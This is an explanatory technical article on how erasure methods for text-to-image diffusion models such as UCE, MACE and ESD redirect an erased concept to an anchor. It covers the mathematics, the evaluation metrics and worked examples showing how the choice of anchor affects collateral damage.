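# Choosing anchor and replacement concepts when erasing a concept from a text-to-image model

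## What is an anchor concept, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Concept erasure edits a text-to-image model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as an artist's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character or nudity. Most methods redirect prompts for the erased concept to something else, called the anchor. If a developer erases the dog breed English springer and picks "dog" as the anchor, the prompt "a photo of an English springer" should produce a different kind of dog.

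Text-to-image models learn from captioned images scraped from the web, including copyrighted work and personal photographs. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that every creator should be able to opt out at any time. They also wanted to stop models from reproducing individual training images. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in *I-CARE* and conclude that companies need a way to remove particular users' data from trained models.

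Retraining a model from scratch for each request costs too much. Filters on prompts or finished images are cheaper, but they produce false alarms and misses (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025, *Erasing with Precision*), and users can easily bypass them (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*). An edit to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is included in every copy of the edited model.

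### From prompt to picture

Most erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion, usually version 1.4 from 2022. It is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ goes into a real image $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets how much of the image remains, since $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. A neural network predicts the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, over about 30 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

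A text encoder converts the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and captions in one shared numerical space, so that a picture lands near text describing it. The embedding then affects every denoising step through the cross-attention layers (*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). In each of these layers, two matrices, the key and value projections, multiply the text embedding to produce keys and values. The layer compares each patch of the emerging image with the keys to determine how much weight each word gets there, then uses those weights to mix the values for that patch. Following earlier work, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes the values as the pathway for what appears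 in the picture. Many erasure methods change only these two matrices.

One more ingredient, guidance, strengthens the prompt's effect. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

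Upman and colleagues set the scale $s$ to 7.5, a common value. Guidance matters for anchors because the model already has a response to the empty prompt. If an edit makes the response to "English springer" equal to that response, the bracket is zero and the model generates an image as if the prompt were empty.

### The redirection objective

Erasure does not strictly need an anchor. Kumari and colleagues first tried to make the model worse at the erased concept by maximising its training error on images of that concept while keeping the weights close to their original values. This also made the model worse at closely related concepts. They therefore had the user choose an anchor, a concept for the model to generate instead, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat.

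Most later methods fit one general formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones, $c_e$ for the erased concept, $c_a$ for the anchor and $c_r$ for a retained concept, one that the model should go on drawing as before:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c_r} \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\rVert^2$$

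The first term pulls the edited model's noise prediction for the erased concept towards the original model's prediction for the anchor. The second penalises any change in the model's response to retained concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Bui and colleagues write the objective this way, with a single neutral concept in the second term. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a set of retained concepts and any measure of difference. Both terms act on the same weights, so an edit aimed at one breed can affect others.

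Implementations differ in what they compare. Kumari and colleagues tested one version that matches noise predictions and another that retrains the model on mismatched captions and images, such as "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat. Matching noise predictions converged faster and did better on surrounding concepts. Closed-form edits use no images and instead compare the key and value matrices' outputs for the two text embeddings. In each case, the anchor is the reference that the edit tries to reproduce.

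### Kinds of anchor

For the English springer, the usual candidates are as follows.

| Kind of anchor | Example | Relation to the erased concept |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "springer spaniel" | another name for much the same dogs |
| Sibling | Clumber spaniel | a different breed under the same parent category |
| Superclass | dog | a broader category that contains the breed |
| Unrelated | garbage truck | no meaningful connection |
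| Empty prompt | no text | the model's output without instructions |
| Optimised | a weighted mix of several concepts' embeddings | found by numerical search, and it may match no word |

The borders between these kinds are less sharp than they look in the table, because what counts as a synonym for an anchor depends on what the model draws, and the dictionary is only a rough guide to that. Bui and colleagues looked for synonyms with a thesaurus, a chatbot and an image search, then had the unedited model draw each candidate and ran an image classifier on the results. They kept a candidate if the original concept was among the classifier's top five predictions for more than half the images. For "springer spaniel", the top prediction was English springer for 95% of images, compared with 92.4% when the prompt used the breed's own name. "Welsh springer spaniel" and "English cocker spaniel" also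 passed, though a dog breeder would call both of them siblings.

Sibling concepts also need a definition. Zhang and colleagues require that the anchor share a parent category with the erased concept and exclude its defining attributes. Bui and colleagues instead measured how often a classifier confused two concepts. The classifier put Clumber spaniel among its ten best guesses for 315 of 500 generated pictures of English springers, and Border collie for only 39, so they ranked the Clumber spaniel as much more closely related to the English springer.

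A superclass is not unique either, since an English springer is a spaniel, a dog and an animal. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses the immediate parent category or, where no clear parent exists, a plainly different concept of the same type. Many developers still pick anchors by hand. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) assumes that the user names a generic anchor, and its list includes "person" for celebrities, "dressed person" for nudity, "robot" for R2D2 and "laptop" for MacBook. Some choices don't fit neatly into any row of the table, such as when Benitez Pereira and colleagues redirected the Griffon Bruxellois, a small dog, to "cat".

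The papers use conflicting terms. Kumari and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues call the erased concept the "target" and its replacement the "anchor". Bui and colleagues call the replacement the "target concept", and in their experiments they use "anchor concept" for the breed or object they erase. Upman and colleagues call retained concepts "anchors", and their method uses them to work out what not to remove. Benitez Pereira and colleagues call the replacement the "overwrite" concept. They call damage to retained concepts "interference", and criticise the older terms "concept adjacency" and "collateral forgetting" for assuming a cause or describing only one consequence.

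### How researchers judge an anchor

A poor anchor can do harm in several ways. It may cause collateral damage, which is the loss of concepts the model was meant to keep. For example, a model made to forget the English springer may no longer be able to draw a Clumber spaniel. A poor anchor may also leave the removal incomplete, so that the model still draws springers when a user types a synonym or describes the dog without naming it. Or it may make the pictures implausible. Someone who asks for an English springer on a beach should get a coherent picture of a beach, probably with some other dog on it. Similarly, Fuchi and Takagi say that once a model has forgotten Elon Musk, "a photo of Elon Musk" should ideally show a different person.

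Classifier accuracy is the most direct measure of collateral damage and of completeness. Bui and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often a classifier's top five guesses included the right category. The drop in this share from the original model to the edited one measures the edit's effect on that category. It should be large for the erased concept and near zero for the rest. The comparison with the original model is essential because classifiers also make mistakes on images from unedited models. For Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of cassette players, the classifier's first guess was right only 5.4% of the time, although its top five included the right answer 96.6% of the time.

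When the anchor is a sibling of the erased concept, counting the classifier's top five guesses can make a successful redirection look like a failure, because a good picture of a Clumber spaniel may well have English springer among those guesses. If only the first guess counts, a dog that is still mostly springer can pass as erased because the classifier labels it a neighbouring breed. Whether an edit is judged to have worked therefore depends partly on how many guesses are counted, especially for the closest anchors.

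Zhang and colleagues sort their test prompts into groups, with 200 images for each prompt condition, and use CLIP as the classifier. Accuracy should fall on the erased concept ($Acc_e$) and on its synonyms ($Acc_g$), and stay high on random unrelated concepts ($Acc_s$) and on close neighbours ($Acc_b$). They combine the first three into a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one part is bad:

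$$H_o = \frac{3}{(1-Acc_e)^{-1} + (1-Acc_g)^{-1} + (Acc_s)^{-1}}$$

This score can look excellent while neighbouring concepts suffer, so they also report $H_b$, which puts $Acc_b$ in place of $Acc_s$.

A classifier can also recognize only the categories on its list. For artists' styles, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a specialized classifier and counts a style as present if it is among the classifier's top ten guesses. For some objects, the paper instead uses a yes/no question to a vision-language model. Bui and colleagues found no style detector they trusted, so they used the CLIP score.

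The CLIP score measures how similar a picture and a text are in CLIP's shared space. A low score against the name of the erased concept suggests removal, and a high score against the names of retained concepts suggests that they survived. The score is popular because it works for any concept that has a name, but its useful range is narrow. In the comparison by Upman and colleagues, pictures of Snoopy from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 28.51, and scores after seven different erasure methods ranged from 19.42 to 27.84. Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score on an erased style can also come from a distorted image, so someone still has to look at the pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself uses a CLIP text encoder, so Fuchi and Takagi evaluated it with models that are not part of it.

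For general image quality the standard figure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features across two sets of pictures:

$$FID = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but papers calculate it against different reference images. *TRCE* (2025) compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's, while *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) compares them with real photographs, so their scores can't be compared directly. Bui and colleagues report an FID of 16.1 for the unedited model, so the baseline on their scale is 16.1, not zero.

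FID also relies on a network trained on ImageNet, and Fuchi and Takagi consider it a poor measure for images outside the usual test captions, which come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They used a related measure based on CLIP features and still found little difference between the methods. Of the eleven methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten kept at least 96% of the original CLIP score on general captions after an object erasure, while the score for the other, SDD, collapsed. Everyday captions seldom mention a Clumber spaniel, so these averages can stay flat even when erasure damages concepts close to the erased one.

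Researchers measure nudity with NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. They must choose a cut-off for that score, and the choice can change how methods rank. At a cut-off of 0.3, Bui and colleagues' method left exposed parts in 5.06% of images, compared with 3.64% for AP, an earlier method from the same group. At 0.5, the newer method did better, with 1.53% compared with 1.70%. Studies also differ in which body parts they count. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts breasts and genitals, while Bui and colleagues include feet. The 2026 paper also warns of bias and false positives in NudeNet and adds a multimodal language model as a further judge.

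These tests miss a concept that returns under another description unless the prompts are chosen to reveal it. Fuchi and Takagi had a language model write prompts that evoke the erased concept without naming it, kept those that made the original model draw the concept, and compared the pictures from the original and edited models. After one erasure method removed "Van Gogh style", the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. Other researchers search for such prompts automatically and report an attack success rate, but papers define this rate differently. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* uses it for how often the concept reappears under attack, whereas *TRCE* uses it for the share of images in which NudeNet detects exposed body parts.

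Plausibility is the hardest outcome to score. Fuchi and Takagi give the same prompt to the original and the edited model, have a multimodal language model caption both pictures in detail, and measure how similar the captions are. If the erased concept is still visible, the score is zero. This mixes plausibility with completeness, so a low average could come from a failure of either. Even poor edits also seem to score high. SDD, which severely damaged the model's general drawing ability, scored 0.937 out of 1 for objects, second best of the eleven methods. And because the score rises with similarity to the original picture, it probably favours anchors close to the erased concept.

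*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) also rates the pictures produced for erased prompts. This is one of several criteria it applies to 33 concepts, and no method came first on every criterion. Comparing methods across papers remains difficult, so Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, put twelve erasure techniques and nine metrics into one software library. Eleven of the techniques run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other runs on a safety-tuned variant of it. The library does not yet support newer versions of Stable Diffusion.

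## How does the choice of anchor reach the model's weights and its other concepts?

When a developer picks "dog" as the anchor for "English springer", the erasure method uses that choice to change the model's weights. Most methods do this by fine-tuning, by a closed-form edit, or by a mix of both. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in many small steps. A closed-form edit uses a formula to compute the new cross-attention matrices directly, without training steps. In the simplest case, the formula also gives how every other concept moves and how much of that movement comes from the anchor.

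### Fine-tuning towards the anchor

At each training step, the program takes a new partly noised latent and runs two copies of the model on it. The frozen original receives the anchor prompt, and the copy being edited receives the prompt for the erased concept. The program then adjusts the edited copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two noise predictions. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) cite 100 steps per concept as the recommended length for Kumari and colleagues' method. Gandikota's group used 1,000 steps per concept when they erased artists one after another with ESD, another early fine-tuning method.

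ESD remaps the erased concept to blank text, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods. Its training signal also includes negative guidance, which pushes the prediction away from the erased concept. Of its two versions, ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes only the rest of the network.

Another fine-tuning method, Forget-Me-Not, uses no anchor. It pushes the attention scores for the erased words towards zero, so the model generates the picture from the rest of the prompt.

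A single small training step already shows how the anchor affects other concepts. Write $t$ for the erased concept, $a$ for the anchor and $n$ for a neighbour, meaning a retained concept close to $t$. At the start the preservation term contributes nothing, because no retained concept has moved yet. After one step of size $\eta$, the prediction for the neighbour changes by approximately

$$\Delta\epsilon(n) \approx 2\eta\, J_n J_t^{\top}\,\big[\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(t)\big]$$

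Here $J_t$ measures how the prediction for the erased concept responds to each weight, and $J_n$ does the same for the neighbour. Their product is large when both concepts depend on the same weights. The bracket is the difference between the model's predictions for the anchor and the erased concept. Bui and colleagues similarly argued that remapping "English springer" to "dog" should change the model's parameters less than remapping it to "a photo" or an empty prompt. The approximation gets worse as training continues because both factors change with the weights.

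### The simplest closed-form edit

The mathematics is the same for the key and value matrices, so call either one $W$ and its edited version $W'$. The aim is to make the edited layer respond to the erased concept as the original layer responded to the anchor, so that $W't = Wa$. Many matrices would satisfy this, and most of them would wreck everything else the layer does. The edit therefore also has to keep $W'$ close to $W$:

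$$\min_{W'}\; \lVert W't - Wa\rVert^2 + k\,\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

The constant $k$ sets the price of changing the matrix. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$(W't - Wa)\,t^\top + k\,(W'-W) = 0$$

Writing $W' = W + \Delta$ and moving everything without $\Delta$ to the right gives

$$\Delta\,(t\,t^\top + kI) = W(a-t)\,t^\top$$

Because $t^\top(t\,t^\top + kI) = (t\cdot t + k)\,t^\top$, dividing the right-hand side by $t\cdot t + k$ solves the equation:

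$$W' = W + \frac{W(a-t)\,t^\top}{t\cdot t + k}$$

To see what happens to a neighbour, multiply both sides by its embedding $n$. Its key or value shifts by

$$W'n - Wn = W(a-t)\,\frac{t\cdot n}{t\cdot t + k}$$

The damage to a neighbour is thus the product of the anchor's distance from the erased concept and the neighbour's overlap with the erased concept. The distance is taken after multiplying by $W$, so two anchors that are equally far from "English springer" in CLIP's embeddings may do different amounts of damage. The overlap is the dot product $t\cdot n$, taken before the multiplication.

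Dividing the neighbour's shift by the erased concept's own shift leaves $(t\cdot n)/(t\cdot t)$, which contains neither the anchor nor $k$. In this simple case, then, a better anchor reduces the damage to every neighbour but can't move damage from one neighbour to another. Raising $k$ also reduces the damage, but it reduces the erased concept's shift by the same proportion. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) proves a related lower bound on how far a non-target embedding moves as a fraction of the erased concept's movement. It concludes that an optimal least-squares solution can still damage concepts that correlate with the erased one.

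### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, $k$ is close to zero, and $W$ is the identity matrix, so outputs equal inputs. The erased concept is at $t = (1, 0)$ and a close neighbour is at $n = (0.8, 0.6)$, so their overlap is 0.8.

For a near anchor at $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the difference $a - t$ is $(-0.4, 0.8)$. Multiplying this by the overlap, 0.8, gives the neighbour's shift, $(-0.32, 0.64)$, which has a length of about 0.72. For a far anchor at $(-1, 0)$, the difference is $(-2, 0)$ and the neighbour shifts by $(-1.6, 0)$, a length of 1.6. The far anchor therefore moves the neighbour more than twice as far, even though the erased concept and the neighbour are the same in both cases.

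The table adds two further anchors and a more distant retained concept at $(0.1, 0.995)$, whose overlap with the erased concept is only 0.1.

| Anchor | Position | Distance from erased concept | Shift of close neighbour | Shift of distant concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Near | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| At right angles | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
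| Opposite | (−1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.20 |

The table shows both effects that the formula predicts. A retained concept moves only to the extent that it overlaps with the erased one, and nearer anchors cause less of this damage. With $k = 1$ every shift in the table would halve, but the erased concept would move only halfway to its anchor.

The edit also shifts the near anchor's own output, by about 0.54, because the anchor has an overlap of 0.6 with the erased concept. A developer who redirects English springers to Clumber spaniels may therefore find that "Clumber spaniel" produces a different dog afterwards, unless the edit also protects that prompt.

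### Unified Concept Editing

The simple formula is a one-concept version of TIME, a method for changing what a model draws when a prompt leaves a detail unspecified. Given the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", TIME edits the key and value matrices so that roses come out blue by default. Gandikota and colleagues point out the weakness of its penalty, which resists change equally in all directions. An edit that makes the model draw doctors as women may do the same to teachers, because "doctor" and "teacher" overlap in the formula.

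Their own method, Unified Concept Editing or UCE, adds a list of concepts to protect. With $t_i$ for the erased concepts, $a_i$ for their anchors and $p_j$ for the protected concepts, it minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W't_i - Wa_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W'p_j - Wp_j\rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$W' = \Big(\sum_i Wa_i t_i^\top + \sum_j Wp_j p_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i t_i t_i^\top + \sum_j p_j p_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

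The developer lists the names of the concepts to erase, an anchor for each, and the names of the concepts to protect. The text encoder turns all of these into embeddings. If a name has several word fragments, UCE pairs its last fragment with the last fragment of the anchor. The original matrix then converts each anchor embedding into the output that the erased concept should have after the edit. The program solves the equation once for the key matrix and once for the value matrix of each layer, which takes less than a minute in total.

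Gandikota and colleagues used "art" as the anchor for artists such as Kelly McKernan, and the empty prompt for nudity. Any point in embedding space can serve as an anchor in the equation, including one that matches no word. To balance the gender or race of the people a model draws for "doctor", they used the embedding of "doctor" plus weighted amounts of the attribute embeddings as the anchor.

The second bracket in the solution must be invertible, which requires as many independent directions as an embedding has coordinates. Each protected concept adds at most one, so a short list isn't enough. UCE therefore adds a preservation term for every coordinate axis, and together these terms amount to the general penalty $k\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$ again. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, includes this penalty as the last of three terms in its objective and notes that it both preserves concepts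 and guarantees the inverse.

Protecting one concept can make the edit shift others more. In the worked example, suppose the edit uses the near anchor and must also leave the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ exactly where it was. A second neighbour on the other side of the erased concept, at $(0.8, -0.6)$, then shifts by 1.43 instead of 0.72. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which leaves the edit more room, but protecting a concept that overlaps heavily with the erased one still requires a larger change to the matrix. However, a retained concept that lies close to a mixture of protected ones shares their protection. This probably explains why a long list of protected artists helped in one of Gandikota and colleagues' experiments, where they erased ten artists and checked others who were neither erased nor on the list. With at least 500 artists on the list, the pictures for these others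 hardly changed.

*SPEED* (2025) goes further and allows only changes in the null space of the protected set, meaning changes that have no effect on it. The hard part is then choosing which concepts to protect, and much of the method deals with this. *SPEED* also keeps the output for the marker at the start of every prompt fixed, because changing it could alter the images for all prompts.

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on objects without protecting any concepts, a setup close to the simple formula. They erased ten ImageNet categories from Stable Diffusion one at a time and generated 500 images per category. On average, a classifier recognised the erased category in 2.6% of images, down from 78.2% before the edit, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. For the English springer, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 0.2%. With ESD-u, the classifier still recognised the erased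 category in 12.6% of images, and accuracy on the others fell to 63.2%.

These figures suggest very little collateral damage, but the ten categories include no dog besides "English springer", so the test couldn't have shown what happened to other spaniels. The other categories, which include a fish, a church, a parachute and a golf ball, should overlap little with "English springer", and the formula predicts little damage to them whatever the anchor.

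### MACE

UCE edits the embedding of the erased phrase, but the text encoder also spreads information about that phrase to other words in the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues showed this in *MACE* (2024) with the prompt "puppy on the grass". They replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit that changes only the erased phrase can therefore be incomplete, even with a well-chosen anchor.

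MACE, short for mass concept erasure, begins with a closed-form edit of the surrounding words. Take the prompts "an English springer on a beach" and "a dog on a beach". The word "beach" has a slightly different embedding in each, because the encoder mixes in some of the dog. MACE solves for a matrix that gives "beach" in the springer prompt the output that the original matrix gave "beach" in the dog prompt:

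$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W'e_i^{f} - We_i^{g}\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W'e_j^{p} - We_j^{p}\rVert^2$$

Here $e_i^{f}$ is the embedding of a word that surrounds the erased concept in a prompt, $e_i^{g}$ is the embedding of the same word after the anchor replaces that concept, and $e_j^{p}$ is an embedding to preserve, by default from COCO captions. The equation is the same as UCE's, with different inputs. MACE leaves the keys of the erased phrase unchanged at this stage to avoid affecting other concepts associated with the phrase.

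The next stage removes what remains in the phrase itself, and it uses no anchor. For each erased concept, the program generates eight images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and uses a segmentation tool to mark where the concept appears. It then trains a LoRA module, a small add-on to the key and value matrices, to lower the attention that the erased phrase receives in the marked region:

$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M\rVert^2$$

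In this formula $t$ stands for the denoising step, not the erased concept, $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map for word fragment $i$ in layer $l$, and $M$ is the mask. Training takes 50 steps for most concepts and concentrates on the late part of denoising, when little noise remains. Lu and colleagues reason that the early part determines only that there will be a face, and the identity becomes clear later. Changing the early part while erasing Bill Clinton could also damage the model's images of other people named Bill.

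Finally, MACE merges the modules into a single matrix by solving another equation of the same form. The desired output for each erased concept is now its own module's output, and the preserved embeddings keep their original outputs.

Lu and colleagues tested how much each stage of MACE contributes by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with parts of the method switched off, using "a person" as the anchor. A celebrity detector recognised 96.48% of these faces with the unedited model, 67.79% with the closed-form edit alone, and 4.31% with the full method. Accuracy on 100 retained celebrities fell from 93.88% to 85.05% with the closed-form edit alone and to 84.56% with the full method. Most of the removal therefore depended on the later stages. If that holds for other concepts, changing the anchor should matter less in MACE than in UCE, which relies on redirection alone.

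Lu and colleagues paid little attention to distance when choosing anchors. They found no proper broader categories for the ten everyday objects in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, so they assigned each one "sky", "ground", "street" or "forest" at random. For example, "cat" was assigned "forest" and "ship" was assigned "ground". For Melania Trump, they used "a woman" when she was the only celebrity erased and "a person" when they erased more than one. They used "art" for artists and "a person wearing clothes" for nudity.

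For objects, *MACE* also goes back to the simple penalty $\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$, the same term as in the derivation above. COCO captions mention cats, dogs and airplanes, so preserving those captions would have protected what the edit was supposed to erase. The penalty's weight, which corresponds to $k$, ranged from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships. With this much variation, the weight may have affected the results as much as the anchors did.

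The comparison below comes from the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 experiment, in which each method erased the ten objects one at a time and CLIP classified the images.

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Its synonyms still recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% |
| Kumari and colleagues (fine-tuning) | 98.34% | 83.38% | 98.56% |
| ESD-x (fine-tuning) | 26.93% | 31.61% | 97.32% |
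| ESD-u (fine-tuning) | 18.27% | 16.26% | 86.76% |
| UCE (closed form) | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% |
| MACE (both) | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% |

Kumari and colleagues' method left the erased objects almost untouched here, and Lu and colleagues remark that it removes specific features of a subject without removing the subject. ESD-u damaged other objects much more than ESD-x, although both redirect to blank text, so the choice of which weights to change clearly affects the damage. The table can't isolate the anchor's effect, because each method ran with its own recommended settings. Damage to the neighbours that matter most is also hard to see in the averages. CIFAR-10 contains close pairs such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, and severe damage to one of the nine other classes would lower the average by only a few points.

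Closed-form edits have also spread to newer kinds of image generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE in its comparison because UCE needs no retraining and doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It rules out MACE for autoregressive models because MACE's training relies on denoising steps, whereas these models build a picture piece by piece. Closed-form edits can also change parts of a model other than cross-attention. ReFACT, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes, applies one to the CLIP text encoder.

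### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula has no list of protected concepts, and it covers only the output of a single matrix. The image also depends on later steps. Softmax, a nonlinear function, converts the layer's attention scores into weights that must add up to one, so changing one word's key also changes how much attention the other words get. The result then passes through the rest of the network, and the process repeats at every denoising step. The formula therefore can't be used to predict whether a shift of 0.72 would leave a Clumber spaniel looking the same or turn it into another breed.

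An edit can also shift the model's response to the empty prompt, and because guidance uses that response to generate every image, the shift can affect all of them.

The length of a shift may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment on the key and value matrices with the concept "cat". Halving all the weights, which halves the length of every key and value, had a negligible effect on the generated cats. Rotating the whole matrix slightly, which preserves lengths, clearly changed them. Rotating each column independently made general image quality collapse. They conclude that direction carries the meaning, and that edits of the form $W + \Delta$ disturb direction, length and the angles between columns all at once. Their method instead multiplies the matrix by a single rotation.

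This was a toy experiment with one concept, judged from a handful of pictures. If its conclusion is right, the worked example should compare angles as well as lengths. The order of the anchors stays the same, since the near anchor turns the neighbour's output by about 32 degrees and the opposite anchor by about 106. But in general, two edits with shifts of the same length could do very different amounts of harm.

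The formula also doesn't measure whether the erased concept is gone. The redirection counts as a success once $W't$ equals $Wa$, whatever the anchor looks like. Choosing an anchor by the formula alone would therefore favour a synonym, or even the erased concept itself, because setting $a = t$ changes nothing and harms no neighbour. Zhang and colleagues found that an anchor too close to the erased concept tends to keep its attributes. When Bui and colleagues compared anchors in Stable Diffusion, damage was mostly limited to concepts near the erased one. Close relatives of the erased concept preserved other concepts best, and synonyms erased it least.

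## What happens when the anchor is an empty prompt or a broader category?

A developer can choose an anchor for a concept such as the English springer without running a search, because the empty prompt is available for every concept and most concepts have a broader category that a user can name. The best-known fine-tuning methods of 2023 used these two anchors, and researchers still use both.

### Pushing past the empty prompt

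Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. They wanted an image to become less likely the more clearly it shows the erased concept. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the original model draws image $x$, and $P(c_e\mid x)$ for the probability that the erased concept's name fits that image. The edited model should then draw images in proportion to

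$$P'(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

A diffusion model never computes these probabilities, but its noise predictions stand in for the gradients of their logarithms. By Bayes' rule, $P(c_e\mid x)$ equals $P(x\mid c_e)\,P(c_e)/P(x)$, so the logarithm of the fraction above is, up to a constant,

$$\log P(x) - \eta\,\big[\log P(x\mid c_e) - \log P(x)\big]$$

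Replacing each gradient with the corresponding noise prediction gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta}(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the concept's direction, the difference that its name makes to the prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference to strengthen a prompt, while ESD subtracts one, which is why the technique is called negative guidance. With $\eta = 0$, the target would be the response to the empty prompt. With $\eta = 1$, it is as far from that response as the concept's response is, but in the opposite direction. Gandikota and colleagues amplified the bracket tenfold and decoded it into an image, which showed recognisable styles and attributes of the concept.

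Training needs no images and no text except the concept's name. At each step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised image of the concept. The frozen original model then makes two predictions for that image, one with the concept's name and one with the empty prompt, and the training target combines them.

Whoever uses the edited model still applies guidance on top of this. Suppose that training reached its target exactly and left the response to the empty prompt alone. Putting the target into the guidance formula then gives

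$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) - s\,\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

At the usual scale of $s = 7.5$ and with $\eta = 1$, a prompt for an English springer therefore steers the picture away from springers as strongly as it would normally steer it towards them. Training only approximates this result, but the result explains why an ESD edit with a modest $\eta$ can have a strong effect.

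A user study in the ESD paper suggests that the method moves images well away from an artist's style. Thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and one more image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The average was 3.85 for other works by the same artist, 3.16 for works by a similar human artist, and 3.21 for imitations by the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. After editing with ESD-x, the version that changes only cross-attention, the model's imitations averaged 1.12. An edit that replaced the artist with a similar one would probably have scored nearer 3. A negative prompt, which puts the artist's name in place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula and leaves the weights unchanged, scored 2.22.

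A larger $\eta$ removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated concepts. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u, the version that changes the layers outside cross-attention, then tested the model on ten unrelated object categories, with 1,000 images of each.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity cases removed | Fall in accuracy on unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
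| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the setting from 1 to 10 reduced nudity by another nine points but made the damage almost five times as large. The weakest setting was already fairly effective. On 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, it cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data, produced 417 such pictures.

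The same pattern holds for newer kinds of generator. *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance to models that build a picture piece by piece, and the right guidance strength $\eta$ evidently has to be found separately for each model. On Liquid, an $\eta$ of 2 to 3 gave the best balance. On EMU3-GEN, larger values erased more, but general image quality fell sharply. On Janus-Pro, the useful range was higher and the returns diminished.

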